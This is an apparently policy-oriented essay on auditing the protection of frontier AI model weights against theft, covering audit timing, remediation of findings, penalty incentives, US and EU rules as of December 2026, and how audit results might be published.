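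A review triggered by a model's release starts too late, because a thief can use a late checkpoint weeks before customers see the model. A developer could also avoid the review by calling a new model an update. A better trigger would be an event that an auditor can check, such as the first late checkpoint of a training run or the first copy of the weights at a new site.

Timing an audit to a capability threshold is harder still. If tests show that a finished model needs SL4 protection and the company has only SL3, an auditor can record the gap within a month, but the weights already exist. The developer and its auditor would need to forecast the test result and examine the stronger protections before training ends.

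Breaches are the least reliable trigger for a repeat audit, because they can prompt one only if someone notices them. Anthropic's staff learned of their models' break-ins months after the first one.

### Unannounced checks

A company that knows the date of an audit can fix problems temporarily before it. Suppose fourteen people have access to the weights for half of the year, and the company cuts the list to ten before each yearly visit. The auditor would always count ten. If the auditor instead checked on four random days each year, all four checks would miss the extra people in only about one year in sixteen.

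Even a surprise visit changes behaviour once it begins. American hospitals get little or no warning of their accreditation inspections, which last several days. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the patients admitted during inspections had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff took more care while inspectors were watching and then went back to normal. An auditor should therefore first collect evidence that existed before the visit, such as last month's access logs, and then watch how people work.

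Some tests should not be run without warning. Nuclear plants get advance notice of mock attacks because armed guards might otherwise mistake them for real ones, and a separate security force guards the plant during the exercise. At an AI company, engineers who mistook a staged break-in for a real one might shut down a training run. A few senior people should know about the test and be able to stop it, but the staff who are supposed to detect it should not be told.

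Auditors can make many other checks without warning and with little effort. An auditor with standing read-only access could on any day count the accounts that can open the weights, without interrupting anyone. At a data centre, an assessor could arrive with an hour's notice and ask to test whether a dismissed technician's badge still opens the server hall. Both the developer and the landlord would have to agree to such visits in advance, since otherwise a guard would be right to turn the assessor away.

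## Who should fix what an audit finds

If an assessor finds that a dismissed technician's badge still opens the server hall, they can report it within the hour, but the badge will keep working until somebody cancels it. The landlord controls the door, the cloud company used to employ the technician, and the developer's model weights are stored in the hall, so each could reasonably expect one of the others to act.

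Someone has to choose the repair for each finding, pay for it, carry it out, confirm that it works and accept the risk that remains. Even within one company, different people can hold these duties.

### One finding from report to closure

Suppose an auditor finds that a backup program running on rented machines can copy a developer's model weights. Any one of nine engineers can change the program's settings, so a single dishonest engineer could make it send a copy elsewhere.

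1. The auditor writes up the evidence and rates the fault critical. The developer then gets a chance to correct factual errors, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as long as the company can't influence the conclusions. It shows that three of the nine engineers lost their access last month. The finding now says six, and the fault is still critical.
2. The developer's head of security chooses a repair. Switching the program off would be quickest, but a hardware failure could then cost weeks of training. She decides to require a second engineer's approval for every change of settings, starting now, and to rebuild the backup system within three months so that the program handles only encrypted files.
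3. The developer pays, including for some work by the cloud company.
4. The developer's engineers add the approval step, and the cloud company changes the permissions that only its own administrators can change.
5. The auditor returns and asks one of the six engineers to redirect a dummy file alone. The attempt fails. But the auditor also discovers that the engineers have created an emergency account that skips the approval step. They remove it, and the auditor tests again.
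6. Until the rebuild is finished, two engineers working together could still copy the weights. A named executive accepts that risk in writing, with an end date. The auditor closes the finding after testing the rebuilt system.

The auditor should also search the old logs for suspicious copies, because the repair does nothing about a theft that has already happened.

If the auditor had taken the developer's word that the approval step was in place, nobody outside the company would have known about the emergency account. The remaining risk could easily have lasted three years instead of three months if no executive had signed to accept it.

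### Why the asset owner should usually do the repair

The usual argument for having the asset owner make repairs is that the owner knows the system, controls it and is accountable for it, and that an assessor who made the repairs would later have to judge their own work.

The owner's knowledge matters most when a repair could break something. For example, an outsider who disconnected a backup program might not know that training runs restart from its copies. But owners usually know much more about how their systems work than about how a capable state would attack them, and audit findings are often problems they had missed or tolerated. Their knowledge of the systems is a good reason to let them plan the repairs, provided somebody else checks whether the plan would stop the expected attacker.

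An asset's owner controls it by definition, so the owner can fix any fault that lies within one company. But many faults involve more than one company, and the repair plan then needs to list which company is responsible for each part of the work.

The claim that the owner answers for the system is the weakest of the four, because much of the harm from stolen weights falls on outsiders. US rules for defence contractors (eCFR) require a senior official to affirm the company's compliance after every assessment, including the one that closes its open faults, but this affirmation doesn't make the company bear outsiders' losses.

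Auditors should not judge their own repairs, but they can explain why an approval step fails, and how to test a better one, without writing the code. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors in other industries often advise organisations on how a general requirement applies to them. The developer can also hire a different security firm for the repair, or accept help from a government agency that takes no part in the re-test.

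These premises make a good case for having the owner carry out the repair and a fair case for letting it choose the repair. They don't support letting the owner confirm that its own repair worked, and they provide little support for letting it decide alone how much risk other people should bear.

### Why an owner may leave a fault open

In an invented example, a repair costs $50 million and cuts the chance that someone steals the weights in the next year by 2 percentage points. A theft would cost the owner $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion.

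| | Owner | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | $20 million | $200 million | $220 million |
| Cost of the repair | $50 million | – | $50 million |
| Net result | −$30 million | +$200 million | +$170 million |

An owner that considers only its own finances will decline the repair. A penalty for leaving the fault unrepaired would change that decision if it were certain and exceeded $30 million. If the owner thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of having to pay, the penalty must exceed $120 million. A subsidy of more than $30 million would also work, but taxpayers would be helping a company protect its own property, and other companies would have a reason to delay repairs until they were subsidized too.

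The compulsory scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline caps total fines at, for example, 2% of annual revenue. With these figures, the cap makes the penalty too small for any company with revenue below $1.5 billion. A small developer with a dangerous model might then find it cheaper to pay the fine than to fix the fault. The cap is a reasonable way to avoid disproportionate fines, but a regulator would need another way to make small firms act.

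The result also depends on how long the repair lasts. If it gives the same protection for three years, the owner avoids $60 million in expected losses and has reason to pay for it even without a penalty. The incentive problem is worse for repairs that soon go out of date, which may be common at companies that replace their systems often.

Harm to others is the hardest figure to estimate. A developer that put it at $100 million instead of $10 billion would calculate a total benefit of $22 million and conclude in good faith that the repair was a waste of money. Some disputes about repairs will be disagreements about how dangerous the model is, which a penalty doesn't settle.

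Each month the fault stays open costs an expected $18 million, of which the owner bears less than $2 million. Competition adds to the temptation to delay. 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese account of the December Financial Times report, says security experts attribute the weak protection at OpenAI and Anthropic to cost, competition and a lack of government involvement. Giving all developers the same deadlines would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of fixing faults promptly, while a deadline for only one company would increase it.

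### Help that only a government can give

Some fixes require information or powers that companies don't have. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, argues in the same account that stronger protection at OpenAI and Anthropic will take more federal involvement, so that the companies can draw on government expertise and classified threat assessments.

An employer vetting a candidate can check references and criminal records, but it can't search intelligence files for the candidate's foreign contacts. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to the government's vetting programmes and penetration testers. Teams from the National Security Agency and CISA already run free test attacks for defence contractors.

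In all these cases the government supplies information, people or tests, and the owner still changes its own systems. Limiting the government's role in this way is sensible. If officials had administrator accounts at a developer, more people could copy the weights, and after a breach the government and the developer could blame each other. Helping also creates a conflict of interest. If an agency tests a design it recommended, its testers have a reason to be lenient, so another agency or a private assessor should confirm the repair.

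Companies can use offers of government help as an excuse for delay. They don't need an intelligence briefing to cancel a badge, or to fix most of the basic faults that auditors found at defence contractors. If part of a repair depends on the government, the company should state in its plan which part, and when it asked for help. Voluntary help also reaches only the companies that want it. It makes sense for the government to pay for what only it can do, such as vetting, and for the owner to pay for the rest.

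### What may stay open, and for how long

No large organisation can fix every fault at once, so an audit scheme needs rules on which faults can wait. The US certification programme for defence contractors has unusually precise rules on this.

Nearly all of its 110 security requirements are worth one, three or five points, according to how much damage a failure could do. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses the value of each requirement that it doesn't meet. It can get a conditional status with some faults still open if it satisfies three conditions:

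- it scores at least 88, which is 80% of the maximum;
- each open fault is worth one point, except that encryption without official validation can stay open at three;
- it meets six named requirements, which include having a security plan, escorting visitors and controlling physical access.

Under these rules, a contractor can only ever leave 47 of the 110 requirements open, and no more than 22 at once. A contractor without multifactor authentication, a gap the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019, has to add it before getting even conditional status. The Pentagon can award a contract to a company with that status, according to the Federal Register, but the status lasts at most 180 days.

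Within that time the contractor must fix the open faults and pass a second assessment. A contractor that did its own first assessment also does the second. If an outside firm did the first, an accredited outside firm does the second. At the highest level, the Pentagon's own assessors do it. If the contractor misses the deadline, its status expires and it can't win new contracts that require that status.

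The re-test covers only the faults that were open. An assessor who followed this rule in the backup example might never have looked for the emergency account, because the account weakened a safeguard that had already passed.

The rules also let a contractor count some unmet requirements as met, including "temporary deficiencies" that it is addressing in an operational plan and "enduring exceptions" that it describes in its security plan. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) points out that an operational plan doesn't need a repair date. The allowance for temporary deficiencies is useful, since a company shouldn't fail an audit because a supplier's update is a week late. But a contractor may be able to avoid the 180-day limit by calling a fault temporary. An AI scheme could keep the allowance and require an end date for each deficiency.

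A scheme that applied the 80% rule to AI developers without its list of faults that can't wait would be dangerous, because that list matters much more than the percentage. Without it, a company could pass with 52 of RAND's 262 SL3 controls unmet, even if those 52 included two-person approval and the limits on outgoing data.

A single 180-day limit would also work badly for AI. Law360's *How DOD Can Improve Flexibility Under Proposed Cyber Rule*, a lawyers' commentary on the draft rule, warned that the time "will go by fast". That is a fair complaint about rebuilding a network, but 180 days is far too long for a wrong permission that an engineer can correct in an afternoon. In the illustration, leaving it uncorrected for that long would cost an expected $108 million.

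Mitch and colleagues propose deadlines that depend on severity. Their corrective action plan gives a developer, for example, 30 days to repair critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones, with monthly online meetings at which officials can adjust the dates. A developer that doesn't comply could face fines, public disclosure or a halt to training. This is a better starting point, but the first monthly meeting about a critical failure might fall on the day of the deadline, so weekly meetings would make more sense for critical failures.

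Even 90 days can be too short to fix thousands of faults. To meet that deadline, Anthropic would have to fix 200 a day to clear the 18,000 faults found by its internal checks. A usable plan would group faults by cause, since one bad template can produce the same fault on a thousand machines.

US regimes for health records, chemical plants and cloud services often require similar plans, in which an organisation lists its repairs and dates and has to follow them to stay in good standing. Mitch and colleagues found that the authorities rarely punish anyone and mostly use the threat of penalties to get faults repaired. How credible the threat is varies a great deal:

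- FedRAMP can suspend or withdraw a cloud provider's authorisation, which matters to any provider that wants federal customers.
- Officials in the chemical programme worked with each plant on its security plan and accepted alternative measures that achieved the same result. Since the programme's authority lapsed in 2023, CISA can no longer enforce any of those plans.
- The US health department at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about 17,000 organisations each.

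AI has an advantage here because few companies are involved. Monthly meetings with five developers and four cloud companies would come to 108 a year, which a small office could manage. It is harder to say whether such plans make organisations much more secure. Mitch and colleagues couldn't tell which regime worked best, because there is little public data on the security of the organisations involved.

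### Four ways to divide the duties

| Design | Who chooses the repair | Who pays | Who carries it out | Who confirms it | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner repairs and reports | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Approved plan with re-testing | Owner proposes, authority approves | Owner | Owner | Outside assessor | Authority for serious risks, owner for the rest |
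| Government helps | Owner, with official advice | Shared | Owner, with government vetting and test attacks | Assessor who gave no advice | Depends on the scheme |
| Authority can order a halt | Owner | Owner, including lost business | Owner | Assessor, before work resumes | Authority |

Letting the owner make repairs and report them is quick, cheap and good enough for minor faults. For anything that exposes top-tier assets, an approved plan with re-testing is the better default. The owner still does the engineering, but someone else approves the plan and re-tests the result, which are the two duties the owner is worst placed to hold. The main danger is delay. FedRAMP's old queue shows how long an understaffed office can take to approve paperwork, so owners should be free to start urgent repairs before anyone approves the plan. Government help and the power to order a halt work best as additions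 to such a plan.

### What a halt can achieve

In June 2026, a US licence requirement halted two of Anthropic's models, although no audit led to it. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut both models down for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the government's concern.

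The two sides then disagreed about what would count as a fix. Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that the supposed trick amounted to asking Fable to fix a piece of code. The administration wanted Anthropic to "fix" this before Fable returned. He considered that impossible because a model that can fix a security flaw can also find one. Fable 5 came back after 18 days. In July, Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* reported that Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was still available only to selected partners on stricter terms.

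The halt got Anthropic's attention, and its staff were in Washington by the following Monday. But without a specific written finding or an agreed test, Anthropic couldn't know what would end the halt, and outsiders couldn't judge whether the problem justified it. Rasser wants a standard review process that includes remedies short of a shutdown, which both supporters and critics of the June order could accept.

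A halt is also a blunt remedy for weak protection against theft. Switching off a model for customers leaves its weights where they are, and pausing a training run prevents new checkpoints but doesn't protect the old ones. A halt directly reduces the risk of theft only when the halted activity creates that risk, such as copying weights to a badly guarded site. Otherwise it mainly pressures the owner to fix the problem. An order should therefore name the finding, the activity that must stop and the test for lifting the halt.

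### A flaw that only the chip maker can fix

Suppose an auditor finds a firmware flaw in a cloud company's AI chips that could let one customer leave behind a program that reads the next customer's data. Only the chip maker can write and sign an update, so a 30-day deadline for the AI developer to fix the flaw would be pointless.

Such repairs can take a long time. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel about processor flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that could let one program read another's memory. Before the flaws became public seven months later, Intel warned some customers but not the US government's cyber response team. After the disclosure, Intel had to tell customers to stop installing an early fix because the fix made some machines restart unexpectedly.

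Three companies would need to sign a workable plan for the AI chips. The chip maker would commit to a date for the update, and the cloud company to a date for testing and installing it. The developer would commit to interim measures, such as moving its top-tier weights to unaffected machines or refusing to share hardware. The 30-day deadline should apply to those measures, because the developer can control them. The payment card industry similarly lets a shop use a different safeguard if the shop can show that it achieves the same objective. Once the update is in place, an assessor would plant a harmless test program on a sample of machines and check whether it is still there when the next customer gets the machine.

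When an audit finds a flaw in a chip maker's product, government help is valuable because an agency can press the chip maker for a fix on behalf of every customer and discreetly warn its other customers. A halt would mostly punish the developer and barely affect a chip maker with more orders than it can fill. It would be justified only if attackers were already using the flaw and the developer had nowhere safer to put its model weights.

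Some data centres may be impossible to fix. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government on AI security. The study's co-author Edouard Harris warned that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" that nobody can bring up to the necessary standard. According to the study, many critical components also come mostly or only from China and are on back order for years. The public version leaves out details of the attacks, so outsiders can't check how many sites are beyond repair. If a site is, the developer can only move the model weights elsewhere or accept the risk. A developer would therefore benefit from having an assessor inspect a site before signing a long lease.

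### A repair that would slow research by months

As the draft SL5 standard shows, protection against a capable state can slow research, which Rosen says has a real economic cost.

Suppose the only adequate repair would delay a developer's next model by three months and cost it $1.5 billion, including $1 billion of business lost to rivals (these figures are also invented). If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the repair isn't worth it to the developer, even if theft is certain without it. For society, the $1 billion that moves to rivals is roughly a transfer, so the repair costs about $500 million. A theft would do $11 billion of harm in total, so the repair is worthwhile for society if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than about 4.5 percentage points. The case for the repair is weaker if the rivals who gain the business guard their own models badly.

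If the repair cut the chance by 5 percentage points, a penalty would have to exceed $1.45 billion to make the repair worthwhile for the owner. Imposing the same requirement on every leading developer would lower the cost, because less business would move between them. Developers will reasonably object that this does nothing about business lost to foreign rivals.

An approved plan can also spread the disruption to research over time. The developer could start by removing spare copies of the weights and cutting the number of people with access, which takes little research time. It could then try the stricter rules on one team and measure how much they slow its work, so that the authority doesn't have to rely on the developer's forecast. Developers will sometimes accept a delay without an order, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. But a company that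 can choose how long to delay will tend to stop once further delay no longer benefits it.

### A risk the owner accepts and the public would not

Anthropic, for example, accepted a risk when it decided in writing to leave sophisticated insiders outside its security standard. If the remaining chance of theft were 1% a year, the expected annual loss, based on the earlier figures, would be $10 million for the owner and $100 million for everyone else. A company is entitled to risk its own $10 million, but it has a much weaker claim to accept the other $100 million on everyone else's behalf.

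The US military reserves such decisions about its most critical assets for the secretary of defense. The rules for defense contractors include a useful civilian version. A contractor can ask the Pentagon's chief information officer to approve an equally effective substitute for a requirement, and the approval lasts only until the contractor's systems change.

An AI scheme could let owners accept any risk that falls mostly on themselves and require an outside authority's signature for risks to top-tier assets. Each acceptance would name the asset, the attackers it is still exposed to and the interim protections. The acceptance would lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer put a more capable model on the same system.

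The authority could accept too few risks or too many. Officials who expect blame for a theft, but not for slow research, may refuse risks that are worth taking. A government that wants its own companies to win may approve almost any risk. If companies followed the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, full audit reports would at least go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to a regulator. Directors might then question a risk that an executive had accepted too easily, though they also answer to shareholders.

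Even without such an authority, an auditor can list an accepted risk as an open finding rather than a repair, and name the executive who signed off on it.

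## What makes an audit binding and what is published

A company can ignore an unresolved audit finding if nobody has the power to act on it and nobody outside the company reads about it. Whether the company can do so depends on what obliges it to be audited and who receives the result.

### Where the duty comes from

If a developer commits to having an outside auditor test the protection of its model weights every year and then skips a year, the consequences depend on who can enforce the commitment.

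A developer that only announced the audit on its website can usually edit the page. Anthropic similarly narrowed its ASL-3 standard by amending a footnote. A public promise can still have legal force, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about security. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of overstating its encryption, and the settlement required Zoom to have an outside assessor examine its security every two years. But the commission has to discover that a claim is false, and vague claims are hard to disprove.

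A customer could require the audit in its contract, then cancel or sue if the AI company doesn't comply. Contracts can be nearly as strong as law. Shops follow the card industry's security rules because their agreements with banks require it, and a shop that loses its agreement can't take cards. But an AI customer mostly wants protection for its own conversations with the model. Theft of the model's weights might not hurt the customer at all, so it has little reason to bargain for an audit of how they are protected.

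An industry body can expel a member that refuses an audit, but this matters only if membership is valuable. American reactor operators have good reason to stay in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations because their jointly owned insurer requires it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering an AI watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which disciplines American stockbrokers. Most brokers must belong to that authority to deal with the public. No AI body has comparable power over developers.

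Government buyers can refuse to sign a contract without an audit and recover money from sellers who lie. In 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP told the Pentagon that it scored 104 out of 110 on the security requirements for contractors. The following year, a consultant it hired calculated the score as −142. The company corrected its figure only in 2023, after a subpoena, and paid $4.6 million to settle the case in 2025.

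Only a statute can make an audit binding on a developer that has made no commitments and wants nothing from the government. The poor results under the American health-records rules suggest that even a statute needs inspectors to work.

### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues developed four approaches to AI security from these sources of obligation. Under government-enforced standards, Congress passes a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department applies it to every developer of high-risk models. Under authorisation for federal use, developers must meet a standard to sell to federal agencies, through an extension of FedRAMP. Under industry certification, companies choose whether to join, but the requirements are binding on those that do. Under self-regulation, each company chooses its own safeguards, and the government helps with standards, intelligence, staff vetting and test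 attacks.

The last three columns of the table give RAND's own ratings.

| Model | Enforcement tools | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Corrective action plans, rising fines, suspension of operations, public naming | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Corrective action plans, suspension or loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
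| Industry certification | Corrective action plans, suspension or loss of the certificate, public naming | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | None beyond market pressure | Low | Low | High |

Industry certification and authorisation for federal use rely on the same checks: incident reports, regular scans and periodic outside audits. They differ mainly in what a company loses by failing. Only the government-enforced model adds government penetration tests, in-person inspections and whistleblower protections.

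The security ratings follow legal authority so closely that they seem to be predicted from each regime's design, and Mitch and colleagues could not tell which existing regime gives the best security. "High" therefore best describes what a well-funded regulator could achieve. The health-records rules also have the force of law, but their results are much weaker.

The study has other limits. Its 17 interviews, held from January to March 2025, included few current employees of AI laboratories. The interviews mostly concerned which safeguards developers find hard and where the government could help, so they are more informative about the self-regulation model than about the comparison. The case studies cover seven American regimes (the study's table lists eight), and the researchers warn that some features of those regimes may be political compromises rather than good design. The ranking is plausible,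 but I would not put much weight on the difference between "medium" and "medium-low".

### What happened when electricity rules became enforceable

The electricity industry is a useful test of voluntary schemes because the same body, NERC, has run both voluntary and mandatory ones. Utilities set it up in 1968, after a large blackout in the north-east, and for more than three decades nobody could punish a company for breaking NERC's reliability rules. Peer pressure worked fairly well while most utilities were neighbouring monopolies. When wholesale markets opened to competition in the 1990s, NERC's leaders concluded that voluntary compliance would no longer be enough and asked Congress for enforceable rules.

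Congress made grid reliability rules mandatory only after a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force found that it began in Ohio, where a utility had let trees grow too close to its lines and its operators didn't know their alarm system had failed. Companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules, and the task force's first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory, with penalties. Congress did this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. NERC still writes the standards, but a federal commission approves them, and the Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The first enforceable standards took effect in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

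The threat of a fine is of little use if a company can decide that the rule doesn't apply to it. NERC's security standards were already mandatory in 2009, when so few companies reported any critical assets. Penalties eventually became substantial. In 2019 NERC fined one group of utilities $10 million for 127 violations of the standards.

One industry's history can't prove that voluntary schemes fail, and the blackout might have happened under enforceable rules too. But AI developers already compete in the way that worried NERC's leaders. Unlike the blackout that finally led Congress to act, the copying of model weights might go unnoticed, so a voluntary scheme for protecting them could fail for years before anyone knew.

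Defenders of voluntary schemes can point out that engineers had spent decades writing the rules that Congress made legally binding in 2005. RAND's SL3 controls date only from August 2026, so writing them into law now would probably lock in some mistakes. A voluntary trial period, with a fixed date after which compliance becomes mandatory, would leave time to correct the standard.

### The rules in December 2026

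None of the measures below yet obliged a frontier developer to have an outsider audit the security of its weights every year.

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Security of weights | Compute providers | Who checks | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | Only through the developer's own duty | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Orders to repair, restrict or withdraw a model; fines |
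| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, as the developer's own framework describes it | No | No compulsory auditor | Fines for breaking the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | No | No compulsory auditor | Fines |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not expressly | Not as such | An outside auditor or evaluator | A board committee sees to repairs |
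| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the House | Yes | Not directly | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed assessor for the largest developers | Fines for some breaches; emergency orders |

**The EU AI Act** requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. If a developer rents its computers, this duty still falls on the developer and not on the company that owns them. A separate EU directive on network security, NIS2, covers cloud companies and data centres directly and lets national authorities order security audits of the most important ones.

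Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models or appoint experts to do so. That power concerns access to the model and its code, not visits to buildings, so an inquiry into the security of model weights might rely largely on documents.

The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories list the attackers their security should stop, which must include insiders, and keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, which an auditor could use as a starting point. They also agree to tell the Commission's AI Office about a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties some other way.

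California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights, and to follow it. A developer that promises little can comply easily. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must report the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model without the developer having to tell the state. New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

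Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits from 2028. How much those audits reveal about security will depend on the standard auditors use. If they only compare a company with its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy.

Two other California bills concern the market for audits. Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, a developer whose model was certified by a state-approved private body would have a defence if sued over harm the model caused. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. Neither proposal would require developers to have their security audited.

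Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The controls mainly concern what models can do, including whether they hack into systems, and the list of controls does not include theft of model weights. An auditor could read the word "cybersecurity" as covering such theft, but a company could disagree.

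Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe one testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended without signing. This leaves two of the largest cloud companies, Microsoft and Amazon, outside the accord. Google signed, but as a model developer.

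*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since most of the signatories had not accepted an outside auditor before. But a company that dislikes the auditor's report answers only to its own board. The agreement does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

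### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would come closest to RAND's government-enforced model, although private assessors would do most of the checking. It has two kinds of audit.

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own published framework, which must cover the security of non-public weights. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to the relevant records, staff and systems, but could require the auditor to read the records on the developer's premises and take no copies.

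The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer's protections are adequate. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the organization would have seven days to report it.

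This second kind of audit would stop a large developer from passing by promising little. Its test of adequacy is odd, though, because it accepts a model's protection if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor can test whether one engineer can copy the weights, but not whether the model's benefits to medicine outweigh a small chance of theft. A very useful model might also pass with poor security. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could fix this through regulations, with 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and could include something like RAND's SL3 controls in those requirements.

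Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor what it had done or intended to do about each recommendation, and the assessor would then have a week to judge that answer. A bad assessment would not bring an automatic fine, but breaches such as refusing access, failing to publish the report or not following the framework could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. Later regulations would settle when a repair becomes compulsory.

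In the earlier example of a $50 million repair, the owner would make the repair only if it expected a penalty above $30 million, or above $120 million if it thought it had a one-in-four chance of paying. A single California fine of $1 million would not be enough. If the fault also broke the developer's framework, the bill's daily fines would pass $30 million in about a month and $120 million in about four months. The EU's maximum fine exceeds $120 million for any company with worldwide turnover above $4 billion.

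Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to describe the danger, the test for lifting the order and any repair that would remove the risk. Anthropic would have benefited from having this information in June. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days and a final one within 90 unless renewed. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer defy it, which might include a cloud company that kept running a suspended model. Otherwise the bill places no duties on compute providers as such, though it could have, since an earlier Senate bill had a section on the oversight of chips and rented computing.

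The Foundation for American Innovation favours the design partly because the Commerce Department would license assessors and intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. That limit suits dangerous model behaviour better than theft of a model's weights, because officials may struggle to call weak security an imminent catastrophe, and no order can recover the weights once they are stolen. The bill's reporting rules are stricter than California's. They would count any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident, whether or not anyone was hurt, and give the developer 72 hours to report it.

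*Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for dropping the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. This is a serious omission for a security audit, because the assessor needs employees who feel safe to talk.

The bill's future is uncertain. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. As written, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers, and the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the revision's full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

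*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when any bill that has not passed lapses and must be reintroduced. The president will still be a Republican, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law in doubt.

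### What to publish

Suppose an audit against RAND's 262 SL3 controls finds that 250 work and 12 don't. One of the 12 failures is critical because it lets a single engineer redirect the backup program that copies the weights. The auditor could report this in four ways.

| Form | What the public learns | What a thief learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Every finding and the evidence for it | A route to the weights, if the fault is still open | Companies will press auditors to write less down |
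| Summary | 250 of 262 controls work; one critical fault is open | That a serious fault exists, but not where | Whoever writes it can flatter the company |
| Pass or fail | The company failed | Which company may be weaker | Treats one critical fault like twelve trivial ones, or the reverse |
| Confidential report to government | Perhaps only that an audit took place | Nothing, without breaking into the agency | The public has to trust the agency to act |

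The argument for publishing audit results is that a poor result embarrasses the company and lets customers choose a safer one. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about a fifth, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and found no convincing effect on illness. Unlike diners, who can get sick from a dirty kitchen, most of an AI developer's customers would not be harmed if its model weights were stolen, so the pressure to improve security would have to come more from legislators, investors, insurers and the company's own staff.

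The electricity industry moved towards secrecy. NERC withheld the name of the utility group it fined $10 million, though journalists soon reported a name. In 2020, NERC and its federal regulator stopped publishing even edited notices of security violations, because the details could help attackers. This reason is weaker for AI, because a capable state is probably already trying to break into all five or so frontier developers, while an attacker choosing among more than a thousand utilities learns a lot from the name of a weak one. A criminal group with $1 million to spend on one operation might still use a published failure to choose its target.

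Publishing a summary in a fixed format seems the best default. It would give the standard used, the systems and compute providers audited, the number of failed controls at each level of severity, the age of the oldest critical fault, and the risks that an executive had accepted without repair. A fixed list of controls gives the count some meaning, which Anthropic's figure of 18,000 problems lacked. The auditor should write the summary, because a company describing its own bad result has an incentive to begin with the 250 controls that work.

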